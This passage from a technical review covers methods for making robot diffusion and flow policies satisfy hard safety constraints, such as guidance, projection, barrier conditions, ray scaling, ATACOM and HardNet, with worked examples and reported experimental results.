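This theorem applies only to policies that have a density. A regression policy has none, because it puts all of its probability on a single point, so the theorem doesn't establish whether it will hit the surface.

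### Collapse, fold or hallucinate

A generator can raise the density near the surface in two ways. It can *collapse* a large volume of noise into a small volume of actions, or it can *fold* the noise space so that many separate regions of noise produce the same actions. The formula for the density at an action $a$ shows both, when noise and actions have the same number of dimensions:

$$p(a) = \sum_{z\,:\,F(z)=a} \frac{\rho(z)}{|\det J_F(z)|}$$

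Here $F$ is the map from noise to actions, $\rho$ is the density of the noise, and the determinant of the Jacobian $J_F$ measures how much $F$ stretches or shrinks volumes near $z$. Folding adds terms to the sum, and collapsing makes the denominators smaller. If the noise density is bounded and the generator neither folds nor collapses, it must produce some invalid actions. Soh and Lim call this the precision trilemma.

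An ideal flow-matching policy can't fold, because its sampling paths never merge and two different noise samples never produce exactly the same action. It has to collapse instead, so that different noise samples produce nearly the same action. A policy for a precise task should do this, but it makes the noise a poor set of coordinates for a later search for better actions.

This may be one reason why flow and diffusion policies use many small steps. If each step can at most halve the distance to the surface, shrinking an error tenfold takes three or four steps, and shrinking it a thousandfold takes about ten. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so no single step has to contract the space sharply. Soh and Lim prove a looser minimum that also grows logarithmically. They tested the idea on a simplified mug-grasping problem, with seven-number actions near a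 two-dimensional surface. Invalid actions became much more common as the tolerance tightened, and each step had to contract the space less when there were more sampling steps.

Pan and colleagues found that Tool-Hang success rose from 6% with one step to 68% with nine, which fits this account. But their two-step policy, which uses no noise when it runs, did at least as well as nine-step flow with one of the networks. The benefit of refining an action in steps therefore doesn't depend on having a density to concentrate.

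### Ways out and what they cost

One remedy for separate regions is to make a discrete choice of route first, then generate a chunk for that route only. The choice can jump from left to right without passing through the middle, so the continuity assumption no longer holds. Soh and Lim cite better performance from policies with a separate expert network for each mode, and from policies that sample discrete plan tokens alongside the continuous motion. But another component must then identify which routes exist and which are open. If it picks the left-hand route when the left is blocked, even a perfect generator for left-hand routes won't help.

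The policy could also drop every route but one. The remaining route is a single connected region with no gap to cross, so the first theorem no longer applies. This causes no problem until someone puts a second glass on that route, and then rejection sampling and CS-Pi have no other route to find.

Always starting from $z=0$, with no random noise, seems even simpler. When Pan and colleagues tried this, the success rate was the same as with random noise on Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place), at 97%, and on a kitchen benchmark, at 99%. On Tool-Hang it fell from 80% to 78%. But starting from zero could fail badly if a policy has actually learned two equally likely routes. In the one-number example above, $x = Lz$, it gives $x=0$, which sends the cup straight into the glass.

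For thin sets, engineers can describe the surface with *charts*, which are local coordinate systems. The policy chooses a point on a chart and a formula converts it to an action on the surface, so the policy no longer has to concentrate its density in the full action space. However, the engineers need to know the equations of the surface, and a single chart often can't cover all of it without a seam, just as no single flat map covers the globe without one. Using several charts brings back a discrete choice. Engineers can also correct the action afterwards, for example with a controller that responds to touch, but this relies on the correction being accurate.

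### Do trained policies have separate modes?

The first theorem matters only for policies that generate more than one route, and there is good evidence that policies on common benchmarks don't. When Pan and colleagues replaced a random sample with the mean of 64 samples, success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on the kitchen benchmark and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang. They attribute this to the data, which rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation because observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few.

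Datres and colleagues looked at the data instead of the policies. They grouped similar observations, clustered the actions that followed and estimated the average number of modes. The method recovered almost exactly the right number on their four navigation tasks. For chunks of 10 and 30 steps, it gave:

| Dataset | Modes, 10 steps | Modes, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
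| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The tissue data were collected for the study on a surgical robot, so that the task would have two valid strategies. Ordinary regression averaged the two and never succeeded. So separate modes occur on real robots and can matter a lot, but most popular benchmarks hardly contain them.

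An average over a whole dataset can hide a few ambiguous moments. *MARS Policy* (2026) points out that a task may need several modes in some phases and only one in others. If the arm faces a choice for half a second in each run, the average number of modes will be close to 1, even though every run includes that choice.

A single cluster of samples also doesn't prove that the data had a single mode. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, started Push-T with the block turned exactly the wrong way round, so that pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. They added a mirror image of each demonstration to every training batch, so the two directions were exactly balanced. Ten diffusion policies with different random seeds still each went mostly one way, in 97.6% of runs on average, and eight of them never used the other direction in 50 runs. The dominant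 direction varied between seeds.

The problem came from the trained networks, which responded too weakly to the noise. When the input moved from one mode towards the other, their predictions changed only 5.6% as much as those of a denoiser computed directly from the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues ran the same sampler with the computed denoiser, and it produced both directions about equally often, so the sampling procedure was not the cause.

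These policies had, in effect, unintentionally dropped a route. That protects them from the gap but also removes the fallback. Zhang and colleagues restored the lost modes by changing how training pairs noise with actions, so that similar actions get similar noise. The less common direction in Push-T rose from 2.4% of runs to 35%, with no loss in task performance. On a task with four modes, rotating a QR code, the recovered mode succeeded in only 40% of its attempts, and overall success fell from 87% to 73%. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, restoring an even split between the arms lowered success from 75% to 60% and from 100% to 90%, with a single trained policy of each kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the recovered modes were still being learned. Actions that land between modes could cause a similar drop, and the success rates don't distinguish the two explanations.

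### Larger models and the choice of route

It is unclear whether separate modes will matter more for large models that learn many tasks. More demonstrators will do the same task in more ways, and a vague instruction such as "tidy the table" leaves many choices open. Longer chunks may also contain more choices, as the tissue data suggest. But a precise instruction removes ambiguity. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on all 130 LIBERO tasks, once with flow matching and once with ordinary regression. Flow matching scored 3.6 percentage points higher on the group of longest tasks and 1.4 points lower on another group. One would expect this if the instruction and the image nearly determine the action. However, LIBERO is a tidy simulated benchmark, and both Pan and colleagues and Datres and colleagues leave the question open for larger and more varied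 data.

Even a policy with only one mode for each observation can produce an invalid action that lies between two valid ones. Pan and colleagues found that policies trained on sparse data learn to switch quickly from one behaviour to another as the observation changes. Suppose a policy without noise takes the cup to the left of the glass when the cup starts on the left, and to the right when it starts on the right. A neural network's output normally varies continuously with its input, so as the starting position moves gradually from left to right, the planned route does too. Unless the arm stops short, it will drive the cup into the glass from some starting position in between. The faster the policy switches, the narrower the range of bad starting positions, but a robot that starts in that range will fail every time.

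## Correcting the sampling process so that outputs satisfy a constraint

A flow or diffusion policy generates a chunk of actions over several steps, so a program can intervene between steps to steer the chunk towards the permitted set. This requires an explicit constraint but usually no retraining. Gradient guidance, the weakest of these methods, does not guarantee that any individual sample will satisfy the constraint. Projection, barrier methods and ray scaling each have a theorem guaranteeing that the finished chunk lies in a stated set if certain assumptions hold.

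### Gradient guidance

Guidance needs a differentiable cost $J$, which might be zero while the planned path stays 5 cm from the glass and rise as the path gets closer. Halfway through sampling, the chunk $a_t$ is still partly noise and doesn't describe a motion. The program therefore estimates the clean chunk that the sample is heading for, and adds a push that lowers the cost of that estimate:

$$\hat a = a_t + (1-t)\,b_\theta(a_t,t,o), \qquad \frac{\mathrm{d}a_t}{\mathrm{d}t} = b_\theta(a_t,t,o) - w\,\nabla_{a_t} J(\hat a)$$

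The weight $w$ sets the strength of the push. Each step costs one extra gradient, usually computed back through the network.

The trouble is that $\hat a$ is an average of demonstrated chunks, and early in sampling it mixes both routes round the glass. Suppose that a chunk is a single number, the sideways position at which the cup passes the glass, and that demonstrators passed at $-1$ and $+1$ equally often. The ideal estimate is then

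$$\hat a = \tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,a_t}{(1-t)^2}\right)$$

Now suppose there is a second glass at $+1$, and the cost is positive only within 0.5 of it. Take a sample that starts from the noise value 0.5, which the policy would turn into $+1$ without guidance. Its estimate is 0.06 at $t=0.1$ and 0.23 at $t=0.3$. The cost is zero at both values, so guidance does nothing in the early steps, when a modest push would have moved the sample to the left-hand route. By $t=0.5$ the estimate has reached 0.66 and guidance starts to act, but it stops pushing once the estimate drops to 0.5. No demonstrator went to 0.5, and the network is still pulling the sample towards $+1$.

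The original glass, at 0, causes the opposite error. The estimate for an undecided sample is close to 0, so the cost is high even though either finished route would miss the glass.

Guidance gives no guarantee because it adds only one term to a sum. The sample's final position depends on how $w$ compares with the network's contribution, and a point can re-enter the forbidden region after guidance has moved it out. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in a maze with two added obstacles. Each run was scored by a constraint function that is negative inside an obstacle. The worst values over 100 runs were −0.98 and −0.89 without guidance, and −0.79 and −0.98 with it. Guidance also cut the task score from 1.60 to 0.38.

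A more careful version adjusts the weight as it goes. In *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, the constraint is $g(a) \le 0$ and the weight $\lambda$ grows for as long as the samples violate it on average:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[g(a)]\big)$$

The paper proves that this converges to a locally optimal solution as the number of steps goes to infinity, a limit no real sampler reaches. Even at that limit, samples well inside the set can offset samples outside it, because the constraint applies to the average of $g$. The paper suggests constraining the average of $\max(0,g)$ instead, which is zero only if violations have probability zero. But where it needs a differentiable function, it substitutes $g/(1+e^{-g})$, which is negative for compliant samples, so they can still offset violations. For example, a sample with $g=-1$ contributes −0.27,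 which outweighs the 0.24 contributed by a violation with $g=0.4$.

### Projection

Projection needs a way to find the nearest permitted chunk. For joint limits, the program only has to clip each angle to its range. For a set with obstacles cut out of it, the program has to solve an optimisation problem and may get stuck at a poor solution or find none. If the solver does return a permitted chunk, the guarantee holds whatever the network proposed. However, projection usually makes the chunk less plausible, as the CS-Pi navigation test showed.

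Some methods project after every sampling step so that the network can adapt the rest of the chunk to the correction, but only the last projection guarantees that the output satisfies the constraint. Early projections can do harm because the sample is still almost pure noise, and the permitted point nearest to it has little to do with the task.

Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *DDAT*, use projection to enforce physical possibility itself. Their diffusion models plan a whole sequence of states for robots that have fewer motors than ways of moving, such as a four-legged walker. A sequence is *dynamically admissible* if, at every step, some allowed motor command $u$ takes the robot from the state $s_t$ to the next one. The next state must therefore lie in the reachable set

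$$\mathcal{R}(s_t) = \{f(s_t,u) : u \in \mathcal{U}\}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of allowed commands and $f$ is a simulator. Reachable sets are usually thin, so an ordinary diffusion model has the same difficulty hitting them as it has with the fixed grip on a box. DDAT's basic projection works forward in time:

1. From the current state, run the simulator once for every extreme combination of motor commands. A simulated hopping robot with three motors needs eight runs.
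2. Take the convex hull of the resulting states as a stand-in for the reachable set.
3. Replace the predicted next state with the nearest point in the hull.
4. Continue from the corrected state.

The hull lies inside the reachable set only if the reachable set is convex. A foot striking the ground can make the set non-convex, and then the "corrected" state may be unreachable. The procedure also picks the nearest state at each step without accounting for later steps. In one hopper example, this choice led to a bad state later, and the corrected trajectory drifted far from the prediction even though an admissible sequence lay close to it.

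Another variant has the diffusion model predict motor commands along with states. A small network adjusts each command to bring the outcome closer to the predicted state, and the simulator then executes it. The resulting sequence is admissible by definition because the simulator produced it. For a simulated two-legged walker, the average distance from a predicted state to the nearest reachable one was 0.31 without correction, 0.0005 with projection and zero with simulated commands. The simulated-command variant raised the survival rate from 58% to 86% on the walker and from 65% to 87% on a quadcopter.

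The timing of projection mattered a lot in Bouvier and colleagues' experiments. The hopper's survival rate was 27% when they projected from the first, noisiest step, 65% when they phased projection in at low noise, and 63% when they projected only at the end. On a quadcopter slalom, none of the trajectories with early projection got past the obstacles, compared with 81% with phased projection and 79% with final projection. Training the network with the projection in place made no significant difference.

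A real Unitree GO2, a four-legged robot, also had to walk three metres down a one-metre-wide corridor without feedback. It succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with DDAT and 10 of 30 with an ordinary diffusion model. Each model supplied only three trajectories for its 30 trials, so this is weaker evidence than 30 independent samples would be. With DDAT, the robot still left the corridor five times and fell twice, even though its trajectories were exactly admissible in the simulator.

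### Barrier conditions and SafeDiffuser

Projection moves a sample straight to the set, whereas a barrier method limits how the sample may move. Let $h(x)$ be a function that is non-negative exactly on the permitted set, and let $v$ be the velocity of the sample $x$. The *control barrier condition* is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot v \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. With $\alpha=1$, $h$ can fall at a rate of up to 2 when it equals 2, but only 0.1 when it equals 0.1. At the boundary, where $h=0$, it cannot fall at all, so a sample that starts inside the set stays inside. At each step, the sampler finds the velocity closest to the network's that meets the condition. It does this by solving a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance under linear inequalities. This is the velocity of the sample during denoising, not of the robot. Filters that act during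 execution apply the same condition to the robot's motion.

A sample that starts as Gaussian noise is usually outside the set, where $h$ is negative. The condition then forces $h$ upwards, but possibly so slowly that it only approaches zero without reaching it. SafeDiffuser, the method of Xiao and colleagues, therefore aims for a small positive margin $\gamma$:

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot v \;\ge\; -\alpha\,\big(h(x)-\gamma\big)$$

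A point that starts at $h=-5$, with $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, reaches $h=0$ after at most $\ln 501 \approx 6.2$ units of sampling time. Xiao and colleagues prove that if $\gamma$ is large enough for the starting point and the length of the process, every point on the finished path satisfies the constraint. Their proof treats sampling time as continuous and requires $h$ to be differentiable.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) published the first version of the method, which had no such margin, as a preprint also called *SafeDiffuser*. Its worst constraint values in the maze were about −0.0000002 and −0.0000005. They suggest that computation errors or effects between sampling steps may have caused these violations, since even simple truncation left a tiny one. The slow approach to zero from outside could also explain them. Violations of this size hardly matter for a robot, but they show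 that a theorem about continuous time does not hold exactly on a computer. With the margin added, the worst values in the maze were between 0.003 and 0.010.

SafeDiffuser also has a trap problem. The barrier keeps each point in the permitted set once it has entered. If one point of a path lands on the wrong side of an obstacle early in sampling, it can't cross to join its neighbours later and may get stuck against the obstacle's edge. Xiao and colleagues count a point as trapped if it lies exactly on the boundary and is more than a fixed distance from the previous point. Every point on such a path is permitted, but the path has a jump, and the straight line across the jump may run through the obstacle.

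The basic version had a trap rate of 100% in the maze. One variant relaxes the condition until the last few steps. Another starts with a looser requirement and tightens it to $h \ge 0$ by the end. The measured trap rates of both variants were between 36% and 48%, although the paper's comparison of the designs lists them as free of local traps.

Correcting the samples can add little computation. The plain diffusion planner took 0.006 seconds per step, and a general-purpose solver raised this to 0.107 seconds, or about 27 seconds for all 256 steps. A closed-form solution took 0.007 seconds per step by considering only the two constraints closest to violation, which is enough for a maze with two added obstacles. The task score stayed between 1.52 and 1.59, close to the original 1.60.

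### A tube that shrinks to the permitted set

Gadginmath builds on the idea of a requirement that tightens during sampling. The method adds a relaxation $\epsilon(t)$ to the barrier function and keeps the sample inside the tube where

$$\tilde h(x,t) = h(x) + \epsilon(t) \ge 0$$

At the start, $\epsilon$ is large enough for the tube to contain the initial noise. It shrinks to zero by the end, when the tube coincides with the permitted set. At every step of length $\Delta t$, the program chooses the smallest correction $u$ to the network's velocity that gives

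$$\tilde h_{\text{next}} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,\tilde h_{\text{now}}$$

Take the rule $x \le 1$, so that $h(x) = 1-x$, with ten steps of $\Delta t = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the initial noise is $x=3$, where $h=-2$. A relaxation of 2 would just contain it, and a margin of 0.1 gives $\epsilon(t) = 2.1(1-t)$. The first step goes like this:

1. The tube value is now $-2 + 2.1 = 0.1$, so the next one must be at least $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.
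2. After the step the relaxation will be 1.89. The requirement is $1 - x + 1.89 \ge 0.09$, or $x \le 2.80$.
3. The network's velocity is −1, which would take the sample to 2.90.
4. The sampler draws its random noise for the step, which happens to be +0.05 and would take the sample to 2.95.
5. The program subtracts 0.15, which means a velocity correction of $u=-1.5$, and the sample lands on 2.80.

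If the noise had been −0.20, the sample would have reached 2.70 and needed no correction. If the requirement binds at all ten steps, the tube value ends at $0.1 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.035$ and the sample ends at 0.965, which is permitted.

The proof is short. The tube value starts non-negative, and each step keeps at least a fraction $1-\alpha\Delta t$ of it, so it stays non-negative as long as $\alpha\Delta t \le 1$. At the end of sampling $\epsilon$ is zero, so $h \ge 0$. The permitted set does not have to be convex.

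The proof depends on the order of the fourth and fifth steps. Because the program generates the noise itself, it can draw the noise before choosing a correction and calculate exactly where each correction would put the sample. If it had to choose the correction first, a large enough draw could undo it, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. A robot pushed by a gust of wind has this problem, because its controller can't measure the gust before responding.

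The theorem covers the exact condition, but Gadginmath's program enforces a linear approximation of it. The two are identical in the worked example because both $1-x$ and the relaxation are linear. For positive $x$, the rule $x^2 \le 1$ describes the same limit, but $h(x) = 1-x^2$ is curved. If the sample again starts at 3 with the same $\alpha$, step length and margin, and the network's velocity and the noise are zero, only the correction moves it. The linearised program then ends at about 1.12, outside the set. With 1,000 steps, the error is small enough for the margin to offset it, and the sample ends inside.

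Taking more steps may not reduce the total error when the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, because the error per step is then proportional to $\Delta t$ and the number of steps is proportional to $1/\Delta t$. Gadginmath acknowledges that the paper does not bound the accumulated violation. The relaxation schedule also affects the error. In an image-generation test of four schedules, the largest single-step error ranged from 5.8 to 22.7, though sampling succeeded with all four.

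Gadginmath also derives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the corrected and the original distribution. The bound adds up the squared corrections, each divided by the noise variance at that step, which suggests making corrections early, while noise is high. It can't hold in general when the correction depends on the noise. In the worked example, every sample that starts above 1 and needs a correction at every step ends at exactly 0.965. That value then has positive probability, so the divergence from any distribution with a density is infinite, even though the expected sum of squared corrections can be finite. The error doesn't affect the safety theorem, but it removes the formal support for the claim that the method stays close to the original policy.

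The method worked well on Push-T. The constraint limited how sharply, on average over a chunk, the planned waypoints could change direction or speed. The original diffusion policy broke this limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the corrected one never broke it in 100 episodes. Both policies had a mean reward of 0.92, but the correction increased the time to generate a chunk from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

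### Shrinking the step at the boundary

*ActSafeGuard* (September 2026) avoids the need for a tube by starting inside the permitted set. The set has flat faces, described by linear inequalities $A_i\cdot x \le c_i$ that may change with the observation. At each of $N$ steps, the network proposes a move $m = v/N$, and the method multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + s\,m, \qquad s = \min\Big(1,\; \min_{i:\,A_i\cdot m>0}\frac{c_i - A_i\cdot x_k}{A_i\cdot m}\Big)$$

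The inner minimum finds the first face that the sample would hit in the direction of $m$. Under the rule $x \le 1$, a sample at 0.7 with a proposed move of 0.5 gets $s=0.6$ and stops at 1. Every step stays inside the set, so the finished chunk does too, without any linear approximation. The method assumes that the initial noise is also inside the set. Ordinary Gaussian noise often isn't, particularly if the rules limit how far a joint may move between consecutive actions, so the sampler has to draw its noise from within the set.

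Scaling the whole move can leave a sample stuck at the boundary. Suppose a chunk is two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the sample is on the boundary $x=1$. If the network proposes a move of 0.1 in $x$ and 0.5 in $y$, the scale factor is $s=0$ and neither number changes. Projection would instead move the sample 0.5 along the boundary. If the network doesn't account for the scaling, even a small outward component in its proposed moves can therefore keep the sample from moving.

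For this reason, the method also applies the scaling during training and computes gradients through it. The loss compares the scaled move with the ideal one, $(a-z)/N$. When a face cuts the proposed move short, lengthening that move has no effect, but changing its direction shifts the point where it meets the face, so training teaches the network to adjust the direction.

The team tested this by keeping the scaling but blocking the gradient through $s$. Success fell from 98% to 3% on a shoe-placing task with limits on joint positions and speeds, and from 97% to 95% on a cup-placing task with position limits only. Bouvier and colleagues found no benefit from training with projection, perhaps because projection lets a sample move along the boundary anyway, or because their simulator blocked part of the gradient.

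The same experiments also test premise 1 directly. The team set the limits from the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations, so practically all the demonstrations complied. They then fine-tuned two policies on these demonstrations and ran them without any correction in familiar simulated scenes. With limits on both position and speed, $\pi_{0.5}$ stayed within the limits on only 48% of the steps it executed, and Fast-WAM on only 20%. These limits are tight, so exceeding one isn't necessarily dangerous, but the result shows that a policy trained on compliant data can still violate the limits often.

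Ray scaling kept every executed step within the limits. With $\pi_{0.5}$, average success over four tasks was 81.5% with ray scaling, 75.25% without correction and 76.25% with projection at each sampling step. With Fast-WAM, it was 83.0% with ray scaling, 83.25% without correction and 75.5% with projection. On a real robot that had to guide a ball through an L-shaped corridor, the corrected policy succeeded in all five trials and the uncorrected policy in four, but there were too few trials to tell whether one was better. The corridor isn't convex, but ray scaling can still find where a straight move first meets its wall.

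### Limits on actions and limits on what happens

In the Push-T and ray-scaling experiments, the constraints apply to the policy's numerical outputs, such as waypoints or joint angles, and the theorems place a sample in a set defined in that output space. Constraining the sampled values also causes trouble when those values are compressed codes that a second network decodes. Gadginmath tried the barrier method on an image generator of this kind, and constraints that held for the codes no longer held exactly for the decoded images.

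The 5 cm rule concerns the distance between a cup and a glass, which isn't one of the numbers in a chunk. Gadginmath notes that collision avoidance would require a dynamics model, either derived from physics or learned, to work out which states an action leads to. Let $\hat q_\tau(a)$ be the joint angles that such a model predicts at time $\tau$ if the arm executes the chunk $a$. The barrier function would then be

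$$h(a) = \min_\tau d\big(\hat q_\tau(a)\big) - 5\text{ cm}$$

and the theorem would guarantee a *predicted* distance of at least 5 cm. If the prediction can be wrong by 2 cm, the cup may pass 3 cm from the glass without contradicting the theorem. The operator could demand a predicted distance of 7 cm instead, but that restores the guarantee only if 2 cm really is the largest error the model can make.

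## Action spaces that can express only permitted actions

Projection and barrier methods correct forbidden values after a network outputs them. Engineers can also redefine the network's output so that every possible value stands for a permitted action, which comes closest to the literal meaning of "by construction". Suppose a joint may turn between −90° and 90°. The network can output any real number $z$, and a fixed formula converts it to the angle $180°\,\sigma(z) - 90°$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ always lies between 0 and 1. Every $z$ therefore gives a permitted angle, however badly the network was trained.

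A limit on each joint is easy to build into the action space, but a limit on the distance between a cup and a glass is harder because that distance depends on all the joints at once.

### Moving along a constraint surface

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) analyses ATACOM ("Acting on the TAngent Space of the COnstraint Manifold"). The method relies on the fact that a point on a smooth surface stays there if its velocity is always tangent to the surface.

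If a point $(x,y)$ must stay on a circle of radius 1, the constraint is $c(x,y) = x^2+y^2-1 = 0$. The *Jacobian* of $c$ is the row of its partial derivatives, $J = (2x,\; 2y)$, and a velocity $v$ changes $c$ at the rate $Jv$. The velocities with $Jv=0$ form the *null space* of $J$. Here they are the multiples of $(-y,x)$, which points along the circle. ATACOM therefore lets the policy choose only one number, the speed $u$ around the circle.

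A computer moves the point in short straight steps, and a straight step along a tangent ends slightly outside the circle. From $(1,0)$, with $u=1$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, the first step ends at $(1, 0.1)$. Every step adds 0.01 to the squared radius, so after 100 steps the radius is 1.41. ATACOM prevents this build-up with a second term that pulls the point back. With $r$ for the current radius, the full velocity is

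$$v = \frac{u}{r}\,(-y,\,x) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{r^2-1}{2r^2}\,(x,\,y)$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the radius settles at about 1.005, or 1.0005 if the steps are one-tenth as long. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), an earlier paper on ATACOM, notes that discrete time steps make the correction necessary. So a policy running on a real computer can still leave the surface by a small amount that depends on the control rate.

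The 5 cm rule is an inequality, $k(s) = 5 - d(s) \le 0$, where $d(s)$ is the distance in state $s$. ATACOM turns it into an equality by adding a *slack variable* $\mu \ge 0$:

$$c(s,\mu) = k(s) + \mu = 0$$

The slack $\mu$ is the remaining margin, which is 3 when the cup is 8 cm from the glass. The controller treats the slack as an additional variable, which changes at a rate of $\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$. Because $\alpha$ is zero at $\mu=0$, the slack shrinks more slowly as it approaches zero and never reaches it in finite time.

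For a robot that moves according to $\dot s = f(s) + G(s)\,u_s$, the full controller is

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\,\psi \;-\; \lambda J_u^{\dagger}\,c \;+\; B_u\,u, \qquad J_u = \big[\,J_k G \;\; A(\mu)\,\big]$$

Here $J_k$ is the Jacobian of $k$, and $A(\mu)$ is a diagonal matrix with one value of $\alpha$ for each constraint. The policy chooses $u$, and the columns of $B_u$ span the null space of $J_u$. The *drift* $\psi = J_k f$ is the rate at which $k$ would change if the robot received no command, and the first term cancels it. The second term pulls the state back to the surface. The pseudoinverse $J_u^\dagger$ gives the smallest command that produces the required change.

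If the policy commands the cup's velocity directly and $\alpha(\mu)=\mu$, with the margin $\mu$ in centimetres, the formula multiplies the velocity component toward the glass by $\mu/\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$. This factor is 0.95 at a margin of 3 cm and 0.10 at 1 mm. It slows retreat from the glass as much as approach, but leaves sideways motion at full speed. A steeper $\alpha$ confines the slowdown to a thinner layer around the glass but requires a higher control rate.

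The safety proof uses $V = \tfrac12\|c\|^2$, which measures the distance from the surface. Under the controller, $V$ cannot increase, so a robot that starts on the surface stays there. If an unmodelled disturbance can push the robot at up to $\omega$, the theorem bounds the violation of a distance constraint at about $\omega/\lambda$. With a disturbance of 1 cm per second and $\lambda=10$ per second, the bound is about 1 mm.

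The choice of coordinates can also introduce discontinuities. On the circle, the direction of $u=1$ turns smoothly as the point moves, but a sphere has no continuous choice of tangent directions (the "hairy ball theorem"), so the direction produced by a given policy output must change abruptly somewhere. Liu and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Air hockey with a vision-language-action policy

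In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), Tölle, Gruner and colleagues attached ATACOM to Octo, a pretrained vision-language-action model. Octo had to steer a seven-joint arm so that a mallet hit a puck into a goal. Fourteen constraints kept the mallet at table height and within the table's edges, the wrist and elbow above the table, and the joints within their limits.

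The team fine-tuned Octo on 500 safe hits by a conventional planner. Octo output mallet velocities at 12.5 Hz, and a program converted them to joint velocities. ATACOM then turned these into permitted joint velocities at 50 Hz. The faster rate matters because the tangent directions change as the arm moves, even while Octo's last command stays the same.

At several stages of fine-tuning, Tölle and colleagues ran 500 simulated episodes of Octo with ATACOM and 500 without. Octo alone broke the constraints heavily at every stage, although its training data complied with them. With ATACOM, it stayed within the constraints and succeeded about as often. By the rule of three, 500 episodes without a violation support an upper bound of 0.6% on the violation rate. Octo with ATACOM also played on a real table, but the team did not test Octo alone there because they judged it too likely to strike the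 table hard.

They also fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on about 300 safe demonstrations of a real arm putting objects into a box. Without ATACOM, the arm often hit the table in the easiest task and knocked over obstacles in the other two. With ATACOM, all its motions were safe. The success rate rose slightly in the easiest task, because an arm that doesn't hit the table lines up its grasp better, and fell slightly in the others. The researchers drew the bounding boxes around the obstacles by hand, so this test doesn't show what happens when a vision system puts one in the wrong place.

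### What ATACOM takes for granted

ATACOM needs a differentiable formula for every constraint. Tölle and colleagues call this their main limitation, since nobody can list every constraint for open-ended tasks in advance. A program could learn the constraint from experience, but then the constraint changes during training. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the same policy output then produces different motions at different times, which can make training fail.

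The method also needs the robot's current state, a model of how commands move it, and the velocities of any moving obstacles. Liu and colleagues simulated a point robot among ten obstacles that circled at up to the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of runs when the controller had the exact velocities, in 64% when it estimated them from noisy positions, and in 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

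Finally, the arm has to carry out the commands accurately. In a simulated version of the air hockey task, Liu and colleagues deliberately overstated the arm's top speed in ATACOM's model. The controller then issued commands that exceeded the arm's real limit. When a lower-level program reduced them to that limit, they no longer kept the arm on the surface, and violations became more common. Even with the correct top speed, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation, mainly because of the 50 Hz control rate and tracking errors.

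When motors set acceleration, they can't change a fast-moving cup's velocity at once, so a rule about position alone takes effect too late. Liu and colleagues therefore replace $k \le 0$ with the barrier condition $\zeta(k) + \dot k \le 0$, where $\zeta$ is an increasing function with $\zeta(0)=0$.

When these assumptions roughly hold, a robot can learn by trial and error on real hardware, because even its random actions are permitted. Liu and colleagues' real robot arm raised its scoring rate from 12% to 71% over 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours. The maximum violation in the evaluations was close to zero.

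### Output layers with built-in constraints

ATACOM works with velocities on a surface. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, instead add a final layer to an ordinary network. For an input $x$, the output $y$ has to satisfy *affine* constraints, which are upper and lower limits on weighted sums of the outputs:

$$b^l(x) \le A(x)\,y \le b^u(x)$$

Each row of $A$ holds the weights of one sum. If the network's raw output is $f(x)$, the layer returns

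$$y = f + A^{+}\big[\max(0,\; b^l - Af) - \max(0,\; Af - b^u)\big], \qquad A^+ = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}$$

The two maxima measure how far each sum falls below or above its limits, and $A^+$ converts these amounts into a change in the outputs. For example, let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the speeds of two joints, with the rules $y_1 \le 1$ and $y_1+y_2 \le 3$. The raw output $(2,0)$ breaks the first rule by 1. The layer returns $(1,1)$, which meets the first limit exactly and leaves the sum at 2. It moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the rules already satisfied, so correcting one violation can't cause another. The layer is not strictly a projection, which would return the nearest permitted point, $(1,0)$.

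The formula requires no iteration and is differentiable almost everywhere, so the network can train with the layer in place. The constraints also hold for inputs unlike the training data. Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 to fit a function with forbidden regions, then tested them from −2 to 2. The plain network's largest violation averaged 3.16, while HardNet had none.

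Min and Azizan had to show that the layer leaves the network useful, because a network that always outputs the same harmless value also satisfies its constraints. They prove that HardNet can approximate any compliant function in a given class as closely as desired, provided plain networks can approximate every function in that class. The layer doesn't change compliant outputs, and it multiplies the raw network's error by at most a fixed factor. The proof requires $A(x)$ to vary continuously over a closed and bounded set of inputs. As is usual for such theorems, this one guarantees that a good network exists, but training may not find it. The theorem also covers only functions with one output per input. If a generative policy used the layer, every sample that broke a rule would land on a boundary, which can cause the pile-up that Upreti and Belle found in their tables.

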